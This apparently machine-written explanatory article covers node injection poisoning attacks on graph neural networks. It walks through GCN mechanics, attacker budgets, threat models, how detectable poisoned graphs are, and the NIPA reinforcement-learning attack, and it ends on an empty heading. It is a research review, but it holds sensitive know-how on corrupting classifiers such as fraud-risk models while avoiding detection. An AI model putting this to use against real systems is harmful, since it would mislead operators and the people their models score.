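# Poisoning graph neural networks by injecting fake nodes under a small budget

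## How can fake nodes corrupt a graph neural network?

A node injection attack adds fake nodes to a graph so that a model misclassifies the real ones. The model is usually a graph neural network (GNN), which makes its prediction for each node from the features of that node and nearby nodes. If the attacker adds the fake nodes before the model is trained or retrained, the attack is a poisoning attack. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, credit the idea to NIPA, an attack that Sun, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Non-target-specific Node Injection Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020).

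A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, or edges. In a citation network, each node is a paper, and a link joins two papers when one cites the other. Every node has features, which are numbers that describe it. For a paper, these typically record which words from a fixed vocabulary appear in the text. Some nodes also have a label, such as the paper's subject, and node classification means predicting the labels of the rest. Cora, a standard benchmark, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 links, 1,433 features per paper and seven subjects. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) trained a model on Cora using the labels of only 140 papers, 20 per subject, or about 5% of the total.

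A network of user accounts has the same form, with accounts as nodes, profile details as features, and friendships or follows as links. Sun and colleagues use the payment platform AliPay as their example, where the label would be a user's level of risk.

Links help with classification because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label or have similar features. In *GANI*, Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022) found that, on average, between 87% and 91% of a node's neighbours shared its label in four citation datasets. A model that uses information from neighbours will therefore usually draw on nodes of the right class, unless an attacker has added fake neighbours.

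### How a graph convolutional network makes a prediction

Most of these studies attack the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling. Its two-layer form is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A}XW^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right).$$

$X$ is the feature matrix, with one row per node and one column per feature. $\hat{A}$ comes from the adjacency matrix $A$, which has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ are linked, and a 0 otherwise. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives $\tilde{A} = A + I$, which links each node to itself so that its own features count too. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds the row sums of $\tilde{A}$, so its entry $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$ plus one. Then $\hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$, and the weight between linked nodes $i$ and $j$ is $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$.

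Multiplying $X$ by $\hat{A}$ replaces each node's features with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' features, roughly an average. The weight matrix $W^{(0)}$ turns the result into a set of hidden values, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and a second multiplication by $\hat{A}$ averages over neighbours again. $W^{(1)}$ then produces one score per class. Softmax converts each node's scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, so $Z_{vc}$ is the model's probability that node $v$ belongs to class $c$. Because $\hat{A}$ appears twice, each prediction depends on every node up to two links away.

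Training chooses $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ by gradient descent on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = -\sum_{v \in V_L} \ln Z_{v,c_v},$$

where $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes and $c_v$ is the label of node $v$. Only labelled nodes appear in this sum. Unlabelled nodes still affect it, since their features enter $Z$ through $\hat{A}$ whenever they sit near a labelled node.

### Contaminated averages and shifted weights

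A fake node can distort the average that the model computes for each of its neighbours and shift the weights that the model learns.

When a graph neural network averages features over a node and its neighbours, a fake neighbour can change the node's predicted class. For example, if a node and its two neighbours all have feature 1, their average is 1. Linking a fake neighbour with feature −4 to the node changes the average to (1 + 1 + 1 − 4)/4 = −0.25. A classifier that separates positive from negative values then puts the node in the wrong class, even though its own features and existing links are unchanged.

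Under the GCN's weights, a fake node has less influence over each neighbour if it has more links. In the same example, the real node has $d = 4$ once the fake has joined, and a fake with no other links has $d = 2$, so the weight between them is $1/\sqrt{8}$, or about 0.35. If the fake had seven links, the weight would fall to $1/\sqrt{32}$, or about 0.18. The fake link also dilutes the genuine information, lowering the weight of the real node's own features from 1/3 to 1/4.

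The second layer spreads the contamination to the neighbours of the contaminated node. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the social network Reddit in which one fake node with one link caused the model to misclassify nine nodes. The model's weights were already fixed, so contamination caused all nine errors.

Shifted weights can cause errors even on nodes far from any fake node. Suppose a classifier uses one feature and places its cutoff midway between the means of two classes. The means are 0 and 10, so the cutoff is 5. The first class has nine real training nodes, each with feature 0. The attacker adds three fake nodes with feature 10 and gets them into the training data under the first class's label. The mean of the first class rises to 30/12 = 2.5, and the cutoff moves to 6.25. The classifier now misclassifies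 a second-class node at 6, which it used to get right.

That example needs labelled fakes, but the attack can also work with unlabelled ones. Suppose each of the three fakes has feature 20 and is linked to a different one of the nine real nodes. If those three real nodes have no other neighbours, plain averaging moves their values from 0 to 10. The mean of the first class becomes 30/9, about 3.3, and the cut moves to about 6.7, which puts the node at 6 on the wrong side again. Unlabelled fakes must reach labelled nodes to have this effect, whereas labelled fakes enter the loss wherever they are in the graph.

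The same division appears in the calculus of the attack. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, differentiate the attacker's loss with respect to the graph $G$ after $T$ steps of training:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{dG} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial f}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial G} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dG}\right).$$

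Here $f$ is the model and $\theta_T$ is its trained weights. The term $\partial f/\partial G$ measures how the graph changes predictions when the weights are fixed, which is contamination. The product after it measures how the graph changes the weights and how the weights then change the predictions. Both effects occur on a poisoned graph, so a fall in accuracy after retraining could come from either effect or both. An experimenter has to hold the weights fixed to separate them.

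### Poisoning and evasion, targeted and global

A poisoning attack changes the data before the owner trains or retrains the model, while an evasion attack changes the input of a model whose weights are already fixed. Dai and colleagues express both with one formula. In both cases the model makes its predictions on the altered graph, but the owner trains on the altered graph under poisoning and on the original under evasion. Evasion can therefore corrupt only the averages the model computes over neighboring nodes, while poisoning can also shift its weights.

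Poisoning and evasion are hard to separate in node classification because researchers usually study it in the transductive setting, where the test nodes, without their labels, are already part of the graph during training. If the owner fits a new model to the whole graph before predicting, any change an attacker makes to the test nodes also changes the training input. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) therefore concludes that evasion attacks with static weights are unrealistic in this setting. The argument is sound for a system that retrains before predicting, but weaker for a platform that trains once and then scores new accounts for months.

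*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) describes poisoning attacks as more damaging than evasion attacks. That is plausible, because poisoning also affects training, but retraining can also let a model adjust to the fake nodes. Fang and colleagues adapted G-NIA, an evasion attack by Tao and colleagues, so that it would lower accuracy across a whole graph. They used it to add 5% fake nodes to the Pubmed citation network, then retrained a GCN. Accuracy rose slightly, from 86.5% to 87.1%. The adaptation was rough, since they chose a random test node as the target for each injection, so the result is little guide to how strong G-NIA is at its intended job. It does show that an attack designed against fixed weights can fail when the model is retrained.

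Attacks also differ in their aim. A targeted attack tries to change the prediction for chosen nodes, such as one account's risk level, while a global attack tries to lower accuracy over the whole graph. Contamination during evasion can lower overall accuracy if the fakes reach enough nodes, and Fang and colleagues list TDGIA as a global evasion attack. Dai and colleagues' claim that only poisoning can achieve a global attack, since evasion leaves the weights alone, therefore seems too strong. However, evasion cannot harm a node that lies beyond the reach of every fake.

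### The attack as a two-level problem

Put formally, the attacker who poisons a graph solves one optimisation problem with another inside it:

$$\min_{E_F,\,X_F,\,Y_F}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(G')\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\left(f_{\theta}(G')\right).$$

At the outer level, the attacker works within a budget to choose the fake nodes' links $E_F$, features $X_F$ and, in some versions, labels $Y_F$. These choices produce the poisoned graph $G'$. At the inner level, the owner trains the model on $G'$ to get the weights $\theta^*$. The attacker's loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ measures only the trained model's behavior. The original nodes' features and the links between those nodes don't change, so the original adjacency matrix is a block of the new, larger one.

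The loss depends on the attack's aim. For a targeted attack, *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2020) uses the probability that the model gives to the target's true class minus the highest probability it gives to any other class. The attack succeeds when this difference is negative. For global attacks, Sun and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both use the number of test nodes that the retrained model misclassifies, which the attacker tries to maximize.

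Choosing a fake node's links and features is hard for two reasons. First, the choices are discrete. An attacker on an image classifier can change a pixel slightly in the direction that a gradient indicates, but a citation either exists or does not. Trying every option is also infeasible, since there are about $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ ways to link a single fake paper to five of Cora's 2,708 papers, even before the attacker chooses its features. Second, as Tao and colleagues stress, links and features depend on each other, because the best features for a fake node depend on which nodes it will contaminate.

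The attacker cannot know how effective a candidate is without training a model on the graph that contains it, so each candidate needs a separate training run. At one second per run, checking the link choices of that one fake paper would take around 38 million years.

In practice, attackers approximate the solution. They train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim model, and design the fakes against it. A common choice is a GCN without the ReLU, $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^2XW)$, whose two weight matrices combine into one. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann kept such a surrogate static while they chose their changes, then tested the result on a retrained model. Dai and colleagues point out that a surrogate trained on the clean graph does not accurately reflect a model trained on the poisoned one. Zügner and Günnemann instead differentiate through the training steps, treating links as real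 numbers to compute the gradient and then changing one whole link at a time. This takes the inner level into account but requires a lot of computation and memory. Other attackers avoid gradients and search with reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm.

Injection has one computational advantage over editing existing links, which is that the attacker has fewer options to search. Dai and colleagues count about $d \cdot N$ options for a fake node with $d$ links in a graph of $N$ nodes, while an attacker who edits links has to consider on the order of $N^2$ pairs of nodes. For Cora, that means millions of pairs, compared with a few thousand candidates for each fake link.

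### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's trained weights as well as the data. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the weights but may still see part or all of the graph. Dai and colleagues classify every poisoning attack as black-box because the weights do not exist yet when the attacker acts. This label can mislead, because an attacker who knows the graph, the training labels and the type of model can train a close copy of the model.

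Many poisoning studies grant the attacker most of this. Zügner and Günnemann assume an attacker who sees all features, all links and the training nodes' labels, and lacks only the victim model's architecture and weights. They also tested an attacker with only part of the data. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) restricts the attacker much more. The attacker knows the true labels of only a small subset of the test nodes, trains a surrogate on those, and must then attack different nodes.

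A global attacker wants to raise errors on the test nodes but does not know their correct labels. Zügner and Günnemann offer two substitutes. The attacker can maximise the loss on the labelled training nodes, hoping that a model that fits these badly will also do badly on the test nodes, or can predict the missing labels with a surrogate model and treat the predictions as true. Fang and colleagues tested the second option on Cora with 5% fake nodes. Their attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 77.3% with predicted labels and to 74.9% with the true ones, so knowing the true labels helps but is not necessary.

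### Who labels the fake nodes?

The assumption that attackers control the labels of fake nodes is more contentious than the assumption that they know the real ones. In NIPA, the fake nodes join the training set with labels the attacker has chosen, which is the most direct way to influence the model's weights. Tao and colleagues object that real attackers can rarely do this, since they may not know how the victim system assigns labels. The objection seems right for any attacker on a payment platform, because the operator decides which accounts are risky and a new account starts without a label.

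In other settings, the attacker may also control the fake nodes' labels. For example, if a model trains on the subject categories that authors pick when they upload papers to a repository, an attacker who uploads a fake paper also chooses its label.

Not all injection attacks rely on labelled fakes, although Tao and colleagues describe existing attacks in general that way. Wang and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both define the training loss over only the original training nodes. The fakes in these attacks are unlabelled, and they influence the weights by changing the averages that the network computes for their labelled neighbours.

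| Attack | Type | What the attacker optimises | Labels of fake nodes in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Global poisoning | Links and labels | Chosen by the attacker |
| Wang and colleagues | Targeted poisoning | Links and features | None |
| Fang and colleagues | Global poisoning | Links only; the features come from the statistics of a randomly chosen class | None |
| Tao and colleagues | Evasion with a single fake node | Links and features | None, as the weights are fixed |

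Tao and colleagues' own solution to the problem is evasion, in which the fake node acts on a finished model that was not trained on it. This removes the question of labels but assumes that the owner will not retrain the model before the attack succeeds. Unlabelled poisoning requires no control over labels and is designed for a model that the owner retrains.

### Why add accounts instead of editing links?

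Early attacks on GNNs changed the links or features of existing nodes. Sun and colleagues argue that doing this on a social network would require an attacker to breach the database or talk selected members into adding and deleting friends, and that it is easier to sign up fake accounts and send friend requests. Wang and colleagues make the same case for Twitter and Weibo, where a new account can follow existing users or comment on the same posts. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) also states that modification attacks need permission to change existing parts of the graph.

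How easily an attacker can inject fake nodes depends on who has to agree to a link. A friendship needs the other person's consent. Sun and colleagues expect people to accept requests because they want social influence, but in their formal problem the attacker sets every fake link and nobody refuses. *Devil's Hand* (2025), which studies networks whose users report their own data, limits the attacker to one malicious link to each target. Citations don't need the cited author's consent. Kipf and Welling treat citation links as undirected, so under their set-up a fake paper that cites a real one enters the real paper's average.

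None of these papers documents a case in which fake accounts entered the training graph of a working GNN and changed its predictions. The AliPay scenario is hypothetical, and the researchers measured the damage on benchmark graphs to which they had added the fake nodes themselves. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann note that spammers add false information to social networks and that fraudsters manipulate online reviews, but this is a general remark about false data on the web.

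## What does a small budget count, and why keep it small?

In a node injection attack, the budget caps the number of fake nodes, the total number of links they bring, the number of links on each fake node, and the number of non-zero features each one has. Studies of global attacks usually measure an attack's size by the injection rate $r$, the number of fake nodes divided by the number of original nodes. The proportion of links or training labels that the fake nodes add can be much larger than $r$. On the citation network Cora-ML, an injection rate of 1% adds about 2% to the links and can supply 9% of the training labels.

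### What researchers cap

The edge budget, $\Delta$, is the largest number of links the attacker may add. Both Sun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use an edge budget. *TDGIA* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) and *Navigating the Black Box* instead cap the number of fake nodes and the number of links on each, which limits the total number of links to the product of the two caps. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also requires every fake node to have at least one link.

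If $\Delta$ is smaller than the number of fake nodes, some of them stay isolated. In the attack by Sun and colleagues, isolated fakes still affect training because they are labelled. Sun and colleagues argue that isolated fakes have no effect on accuracy because the classifier easily recognises them, but that holds only for unlabelled fakes.

Caps on links leave a fake node's features unrestricted, so some papers limit those too. In a citation network, most of a paper's features are zero because each paper uses only a few words of the vocabulary. A fake paper with hundreds of extra words would stand out and could also shift its neighbours' averages further. Wang and colleagues therefore give each fake node as many non-zero features as the average real node has, and Fang and colleagues do the same. Wang and colleagues also forbid any pair of features that never occurs together in a real node.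 For continuous features, Chen and colleagues keep each value between the smallest and largest in the original data, and Zou and colleagues cap the overall size of the feature vector.

Sun and colleagues set no such cap. They start from the mean of the real nodes' features and add random noise with variance 1 to every value, so nearly all of the 2,879 features of a fake node in Cora-ML would be non-zero. Fang and colleagues object that this noise may dominate when real features are sparse, which seems right because the mean of a mostly zero feature is close to zero.

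| Attack | Fake nodes | Links | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 1% to 10% of original nodes | Cap on the total | Mean of real features plus noise |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 in most tests | 20 in total in most tests | Average number of non-zero features |
| Fang and colleagues | 1% to 10% of original nodes | Separate cap for each fake node | Average number of non-zero features |
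| Zou and colleagues | Cap on the number | Cap per fake node | Cap on the size of the feature vector |
| Chen and colleagues | Cap on the number | At least one, with a cap per fake node | Values within the original range |
| *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* | 1 | Cap that includes a compulsory link to the target | Cap on the number of non-zero features |

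### From fake nodes to links and labels

A node's degree is its number of links. If the original graph has $|V|$ nodes and $|E|$ links, its average degree is $\bar{d} = 2|E|/|V|$, because each link adds one to the degree of two nodes. Sun and colleagues set the edge budget so that each fake node can have this average degree:

$$\Delta = r\,|V|\,\bar{d} = r\,|V| \cdot \frac{2|E|}{|V|} = 2r\,|E|.$$

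The percentage of links added is twice the percentage of nodes added, because an original link counts towards the degree of two original nodes, while a link from a fake node to a real one counts towards the degree of only one fake node. The formula caps only the total number of links, so one fake node may have more links than average if another has fewer.

Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 links, which gives an average degree of 5.68. At a rate of 1%, the attacker adds about 28 fake nodes and 160 links.

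The fakes' share of the training labels depends on how many real nodes have training labels. Sun and colleagues treat 20% of the nodes as labelled and split them equally between training and validation (checking the model during development), which leaves about 281 real nodes with training labels. If all 28 fakes join them, the fakes account for 28 of 309 labels, or about 9%. In general, if a fraction $\ell$ of the original nodes has training labels, the fakes' share is $r/(r + \ell)$.

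| Injection rate | Fake nodes | Added links | Added links as a share of original links | Fakes' share of training labels | Real nodes with a fake neighbour, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | 160 | 2% | 9% | 6% |
| 2% | 56 | 319 | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| 5% | 140 | 798 | 10% | 33% | 28% |
| 10% | 281 | 1,596 | 20% | 50% | 57% |

These figures are calculated from the size of Cora-ML and the data split, not taken from experiments. The shares in the label column hold only if every fake node is added to the training labels, as in Sun and colleagues' formal definition. Wang and colleagues leave their fake nodes unlabelled, so the share would be zero at every rate. Labelled fakes make up a larger share when there are fewer real labels. With the 140 training labels that Kipf and Welling used on Cora, 27 labelled fakes would be 1% of the nodes but 16% of the labels.

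The last column assumes that every added link goes to a different real node. Even a 1% attack can then reach 160 real nodes directly, and a two-layer GCN spreads the effect to their neighbours. At 10%, more than half of the real nodes could have a fake neighbour.

The injection rate also does not determine how many links each fake node has. Sun and colleagues varied the average degree of the fakes from 3 to 10 on Cora-ML and on Citeseer, another citation network. At injection rates of 1% and 2%, accuracy fell as the degree rose. Their version of Citeseer has 2,110 nodes and 3,757 links, so a 1% rate allows 21 fakes. These add about 75 links if their average degree matches that of the original nodes, but 210 links, or 5.6% of the original total, if they have ten each.

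The GCN's weights help explain the result. A fake node with $k$ links has a weight proportional to $1/\sqrt{k+1}$ in each neighbour's average, so its total weight across neighbours is proportional to $k/\sqrt{k+1}$. Raising $k$ from 3 to 10 reduces the node's weight in each average but doubles this total, from 1.5 to 3.0.

Fang and colleagues point out that giving every fake node the same degree can be conspicuous. They draw each fake node's degree from the original graph, capped at twice the average, which brings the expected number of links below $2r|E|$. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025), an attack on GNNs that use language models to process text, also draws degrees from the original graph and uses rates of 1% to 5%.

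Percentages from different papers may have different denominators. Zou and colleagues describe their attack as adding fake nodes equal to 1% of the number of target nodes, not of all nodes. Their setting comes from the KDD-CUP 2020 competition, which allowed at most 500 fakes in a citation network of more than 600,000 nodes. Those 500 fakes are less than 0.1% of the network's size, even if they equal 1% of the number of targets.

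Link counts also vary. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives a 5% budget on Cora-ML as 798 edge changes. Five percent of the graph's 7,981 links is only 399, so the paper appears to count each link twice, once in each direction.

### Large local changes under a small global rate

A cap on the whole graph does not limit how much the attacker can change around one node. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, separate the two with a global budget $B$ and a local budget $b_v$ for each node $v$:

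$$|E' \setminus E| + |E \setminus E'| \leq B, \qquad |E'_v \setminus E_v| + |E_v \setminus E'_v| \leq b_v.$$

$E$ and $E'$ are the sets of links before and after the attack, and $E_v$ and $E'_v$ contain only the links that start at $v$. In each sum, the first term counts added links and the second counts removed ones. Their method concerns links between existing nodes, but the distinction also applies to injection, where the attacker removes nothing. A local budget would then cap how many fake neighbours a real node can gain. A cap on the links of each fake node does not do this, because many fakes can link to the same target.

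Ten fake nodes are about 0.5% of Citeseer's 2,110 nodes. The average node there has about 3.5 neighbours, so if all ten fakes link to one such node, they make up 74% of its neighbours. If each fake has two links and the real neighbours have average degree, the fakes also hold about 75% of the total weight in the GCN's average for the target. The target's own features drop from 22% of that weight to about 3%.

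Wang and colleagues used this budget of ten fakes and 20 links against individual targets. They conclude that linking all ten fakes directly to the target works best, although one of the attacks they adapted did slightly better against a GCN when only half of the fakes were linked directly. For a much larger graph from Reddit, they instead scaled the budget to the target's number of links. For a target with $d$ links, they allowed $d/2$ fakes with $d$ links in total, so fakes could make up at most a third of the target's neighbours.

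Attacks on a whole graph can also concentrate their changes on certain nodes. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* used global budgets of 10% and 25% to edit links in Cora-ML, where most nodes have fewer than three neighbours. Most of the nodes misclassified because of the attack had more changed links than they originally had neighbours. The paper cites earlier work on generated graphs in which changes this large usually altered the meaning of the data, so a node's original label might no longer be correct.

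That argument is weaker for a real paper, whose text determines its subject no matter how many fake papers cite it, so a changed prediction is still an error. However, classifying a node with three real neighbours and ten fake ones is a much harsher test than you would expect from a 0.5% budget.

A local budget reduces the damage but does not prevent it. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* compares two attacks that edit links in Citeseer, one with only a global budget and one that also caps the edits at each node. A GCN's accuracy was 72.0% on the clean graph. At a global budget of 10%, it fell to 51.7% without the local cap and 54.7% with it. At 25%, it fell to 38.0% without the cap and 45.3% with it. These were evasion attacks with full knowledge of the model, so poisoning by injection may cause losses of a different size.

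### Cost and access

One reason to keep the rate low is that attacks take resources. Bojchevski and Günnemann justify a global budget by noting that changing a link is likely to use some of the attacker's resources. Sun and colleagues treat fake accounts as the cheap option but do not estimate the price of an account or of an accepted friend request.

The same percentage also means far more work on a larger graph. On Cora-ML, 1% is 28 fake papers. The Reddit graph that Wang and colleagues used has 149,177 posts and about 5.2 million links, so 1% would be about 1,490 fake posts with 70 links each, or 104,000 links in total. On a platform with 100 million users, 1% would be a million fake accounts. A targeted attack does not have to grow with the graph. Under Wang and colleagues' scaled budget, a Reddit target of average degree would face 35 fake posts, about 0.02% of the graph.

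Platforms can limit both accounts and links. A phone or identity check for each new account restricts how many one attacker can open. Wang and colleagues note that some Facebook users refuse friend requests from strangers with no mutual friends, so extra accounts do not give the attacker a direct link to those users. The cap of 500 in KDD-CUP 2020 was a competition rule, so it doesn't show how many accounts a real attacker could obtain.

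Researchers also keep the rate low so that the defender does not notice the attack. Sun and colleagues stop at 10% because they expect higher rates to be hard to conceal. *Structure-Aware Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Imperceptible Node Injection* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing attacks add too many nodes and are easy to detect. Fang and colleagues, in contrast, consider their fake nodes inconspicuous enough to inject at high rates.

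### Does the poisoned graph resemble the original?

Sun and colleagues chose their edge budget to keep the graph's density, the share of all possible pairs of nodes that are linked, roughly constant. The calculated drop in density is less than 1% even at an injection rate of 10%. The average degree changes more, rising by about 1% at a rate of 1% and by 9% at a rate of 10%, because the real nodes gain links too.

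They also measured other statistics before and after the attack. The Gini coefficient describes how unequally the nodes share the links. It is 0 if every node has the same degree and approaches 1 if a few nodes have nearly all the links. Mean path length is the average number of links on the shortest route between two nodes. A triangle is three nodes that all link to one another.

| Graph | Injection rate | Gini coefficient | Mean path length | Triangles |
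|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 0% | 0.3966 | 6.31 | 1,558 |
| Cora-ML | 1% | 0.4040 | 6.06 | 1,566 |
| Cora-ML | 10% | 0.4625 | 6.14 | 1,612 |
| Citeseer | 0% | 0.4265 | 9.31 | 1,083 |
| Citeseer | 1% | 0.4270 | 8.38 | 1,091 |
| Citeseer | 10% | 0.4866 | 7.37 | 1,214 |

The values for poisoned graphs are averages over five runs. Sun and colleagues conclude from these statistics that the poisoned graphs are generally very similar to the clean ones at low rates and more distinguishable at high rates. They also claim that this similarity lets the attack evade detection, but they did not set a threshold for "similar" or test a detector.

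The Gini coefficient fits their description. On Cora-ML it rises by 2% at the lowest rate and 17% at the highest. Mean path length on Citeseer fits less well, falling by 10% at the lowest rate and 21% at the highest. Path length is sensitive to fake nodes in a sparse graph with long routes, because a fake node that links to distant papers creates a shortcut between them and everything near them.

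The PubMed results are harder to use because some of the reported values may be misprints. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.6037 on the clean graph to 0.6130 at a rate of 2%, but at 5% it is reported as exactly 0.6037 again. The entropy of the degree distribution and its power-law exponent also return to their clean values at 5%, even though the number of triangles rises from 12,520 to about 14,207 and the edge budget allows more than 4,400 new links. The repeated values are therefore weak evidence that the attack leaves PubMed unchanged.

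Even a 10% fall in path length would not necessarily reveal an attack, because a defender usually has no clean copy to compare against. Someone with only the poisoned Citeseer graph would measure 8.38 and have no reason to expect the clean value of 9.31. Other citation networks are little help because their clean values are much lower, at 6.31 for Cora-ML and 6.34 for PubMed. An operator who keeps dated copies of a network could look for sudden changes, but would first need to know how much the statistics normally change when genuine users join.

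Fake nodes can also differ from real ones even when the graph as a whole changes little. In the clean Cora-ML graph, a node belongs to 1.7 triangles on average. At a rate of 10%, 281 fakes add about 54 triangles, raising the total by just 3.5%. If each new triangle contains one fake, the average fake belongs to about 0.2 triangles. Even if all three corners are fakes, the average is only 0.6, still far below that of real nodes. Many real nodes may have no triangles either, so a low count would not be enough to identify a fake.

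Zügner and Günnemann require their attack on existing links to keep the graph similar to the original. As well as setting an edge budget, they use a statistical test that allows only marginal changes to the degree distribution, and they do not let any node become disconnected. The test does not measure other properties, such as homophily. Chen and colleagues argue that injection attacks can stay within limits on nodes, links and features and still damage homophily enough for a defender to find the fake links.

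## How can reinforcement learning place and label fake nodes?

An attacker who can add 28 fake papers and 160 links to Cora-ML has to decide where each link goes and which label each fake paper carries. NIPA makes these decisions with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which choices bring a reward. Sun, Wang and colleagues described the attack in a 2019 preprint, *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning*, a year before their conference paper.

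The agent chooses only the fake nodes' links and labels. Their noisy features are fixed before the search begins, and Sun and colleagues leave better features to future work.

### One step of the attack

Sun and colleagues model the attack as a Markov decision process, a sequence of states, actions and rewards in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state consists of the current poisoned graph and the fake nodes' labels. Each action adds one link and sets one label, and the reward indicates whether the action helped.

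At the start, the fake nodes have random labels and no links. The agent then repeats a step with three parts:

1. It picks one of the fake nodes.
2. It picks a second node, real or fake, and links the two.
3. It sets the label of the fake node from part 1.

Each run of the attack, called an episode, ends when the agent has used up the edge budget. On Cora-ML at an injection rate of 1%, this takes about 160 steps. A fake node has 5.7 links on average, so the agent usually sets its label several times, and the node keeps the last one.

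Splitting the action into parts makes each step much cheaper. With 28 fake nodes, 2,838 nodes in all and seven labels, an agent that chose everything at once would have to compare

$$28 \times 2{,}838 \times 7 = 556{,}248$$

combinations at every step. An agent that makes the three choices in turn compares only

$$28 + 2{,}838 + 7 = 2{,}873$$

options, about 190 times fewer. On PubMed at the same rate, the saving is from about 11.8 million combinations to about 20,000 options. The agent can still produce any poisoned graph within the budget, but it has to commit to a fake node before it compares the possible links. It therefore needs an estimate of how useful each fake node will be once it has a good link and label.

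### Three networks to score three choices

The agent gets these estimates from Q-learning. A Q-value is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and the best available actions afterwards. The ideal Q-values satisfy

$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s_{t+1}, a').$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $r$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Sun and colleagues set it to 0.9, so a reward ten links later counts for about 35% of an immediate one, and a reward 30 links later for about 4%. The agent therefore plans only for the near future in an attack of 160 links.

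There are far too many possible graphs to store a Q-value for each, so NIPA estimates Q-values with neural networks, using a separate one for each part of the action.

| Network | What it scores | What it takes as input | Options on Cora-ML at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q^{(1)}$ | Fake nodes | The state and a candidate fake node | 28 |
| $Q^{(2)}$ | Nodes to link to | The state, the chosen fake node and a candidate node | 2,838 |
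| $Q^{(3)}$ | Labels | The state, the chosen fake node and a candidate label | 7 |

All the inputs are vectors. A graph neural network method called structure2vec produces one for each node, and the average of these represents the whole graph. A small two-layer network encodes the fake nodes' labels. $Q^{(2)}$, for example, joins its three inputs end to end and passes them through two layers:

$$Q^{(2)} = W_1\,\sigma\left(W_2\left[e(s_t)\,\|\,e(v_{\text{fake}})\,\|\,e(v_{\text{candidate}})\right]\right).$$

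The function $e$ gives the vector for a state or node, $\|$ joins vectors, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weights. The agent links the fake node to the candidate with the highest score.

The node that the agent just picked in part 2 is not an input to $Q^{(3)}$, so the label scores are the same whatever the new neighbouring paper's subject. The agent can account for the new link only if it returns to that fake node later, when the link is part of the state.

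### A reward of +1 or −1

To find out whether an action helped, the attacker trains a surrogate GCN on the poisoned graph and measures its error rate. The agent receives a reward of +1 if the surrogate makes more errors than it did before the action, and −1 otherwise.

Retraining the surrogate directly addresses the inner level of the attacker's problem, since the surrogate learns from the fake nodes just as the victim model will. Sun and colleagues give a reward after every link because a single reward at the end of a long episode would offer little guidance. They use only the direction of the change in accuracy because one link may barely alter it.

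However, the agent's total reward doesn't always reflect the damage it does. Suppose that over ten steps one agent causes one extra error at each step, and another causes 20 extra errors at one step and none at the other nine. Ignoring the discount, the first agent earns 10 and the second earns 1 − 9 = −8, although the second did twice the damage. If the attacker measures accuracy on a few hundred nodes, many single links must leave the number of errors unchanged, and each of these earns −1.

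For those nodes, Sun and colleagues use the validation nodes in the preprint (about 281 papers in Cora-ML) and the training nodes in the conference version. Validation nodes seem the better choice, because a GCN can fit its training nodes well and still make many mistakes on other nodes.

### How the agent trains

The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ it picks an action at random, so that it also tries actions with low Q-values. It stores each step in a buffer and trains its networks on random batches of these steps, a technique called experience replay. Consecutive states differ by only one link and one label, so training on them in order would give the networks long runs of nearly identical examples.

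For each stored step, training moves the estimated Q-value towards a target, the right-hand side of the Q-learning equation. If adding a link gave a reward of +1 and the best next action has an estimated value of 2, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. An estimate of 2.3 is 0.5 too low, and training reduces the square of that error. The value of the next action comes from an older copy of the networks, which the agent replaces only periodically so that the target doesn't shift with every update.

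In the preprint, Sun and colleagues say they chose Q-learning because it was more stable in early experiments than advantage actor-critic, which trains one network to choose actions and another to evaluate them.

### Accuracy on three citation networks

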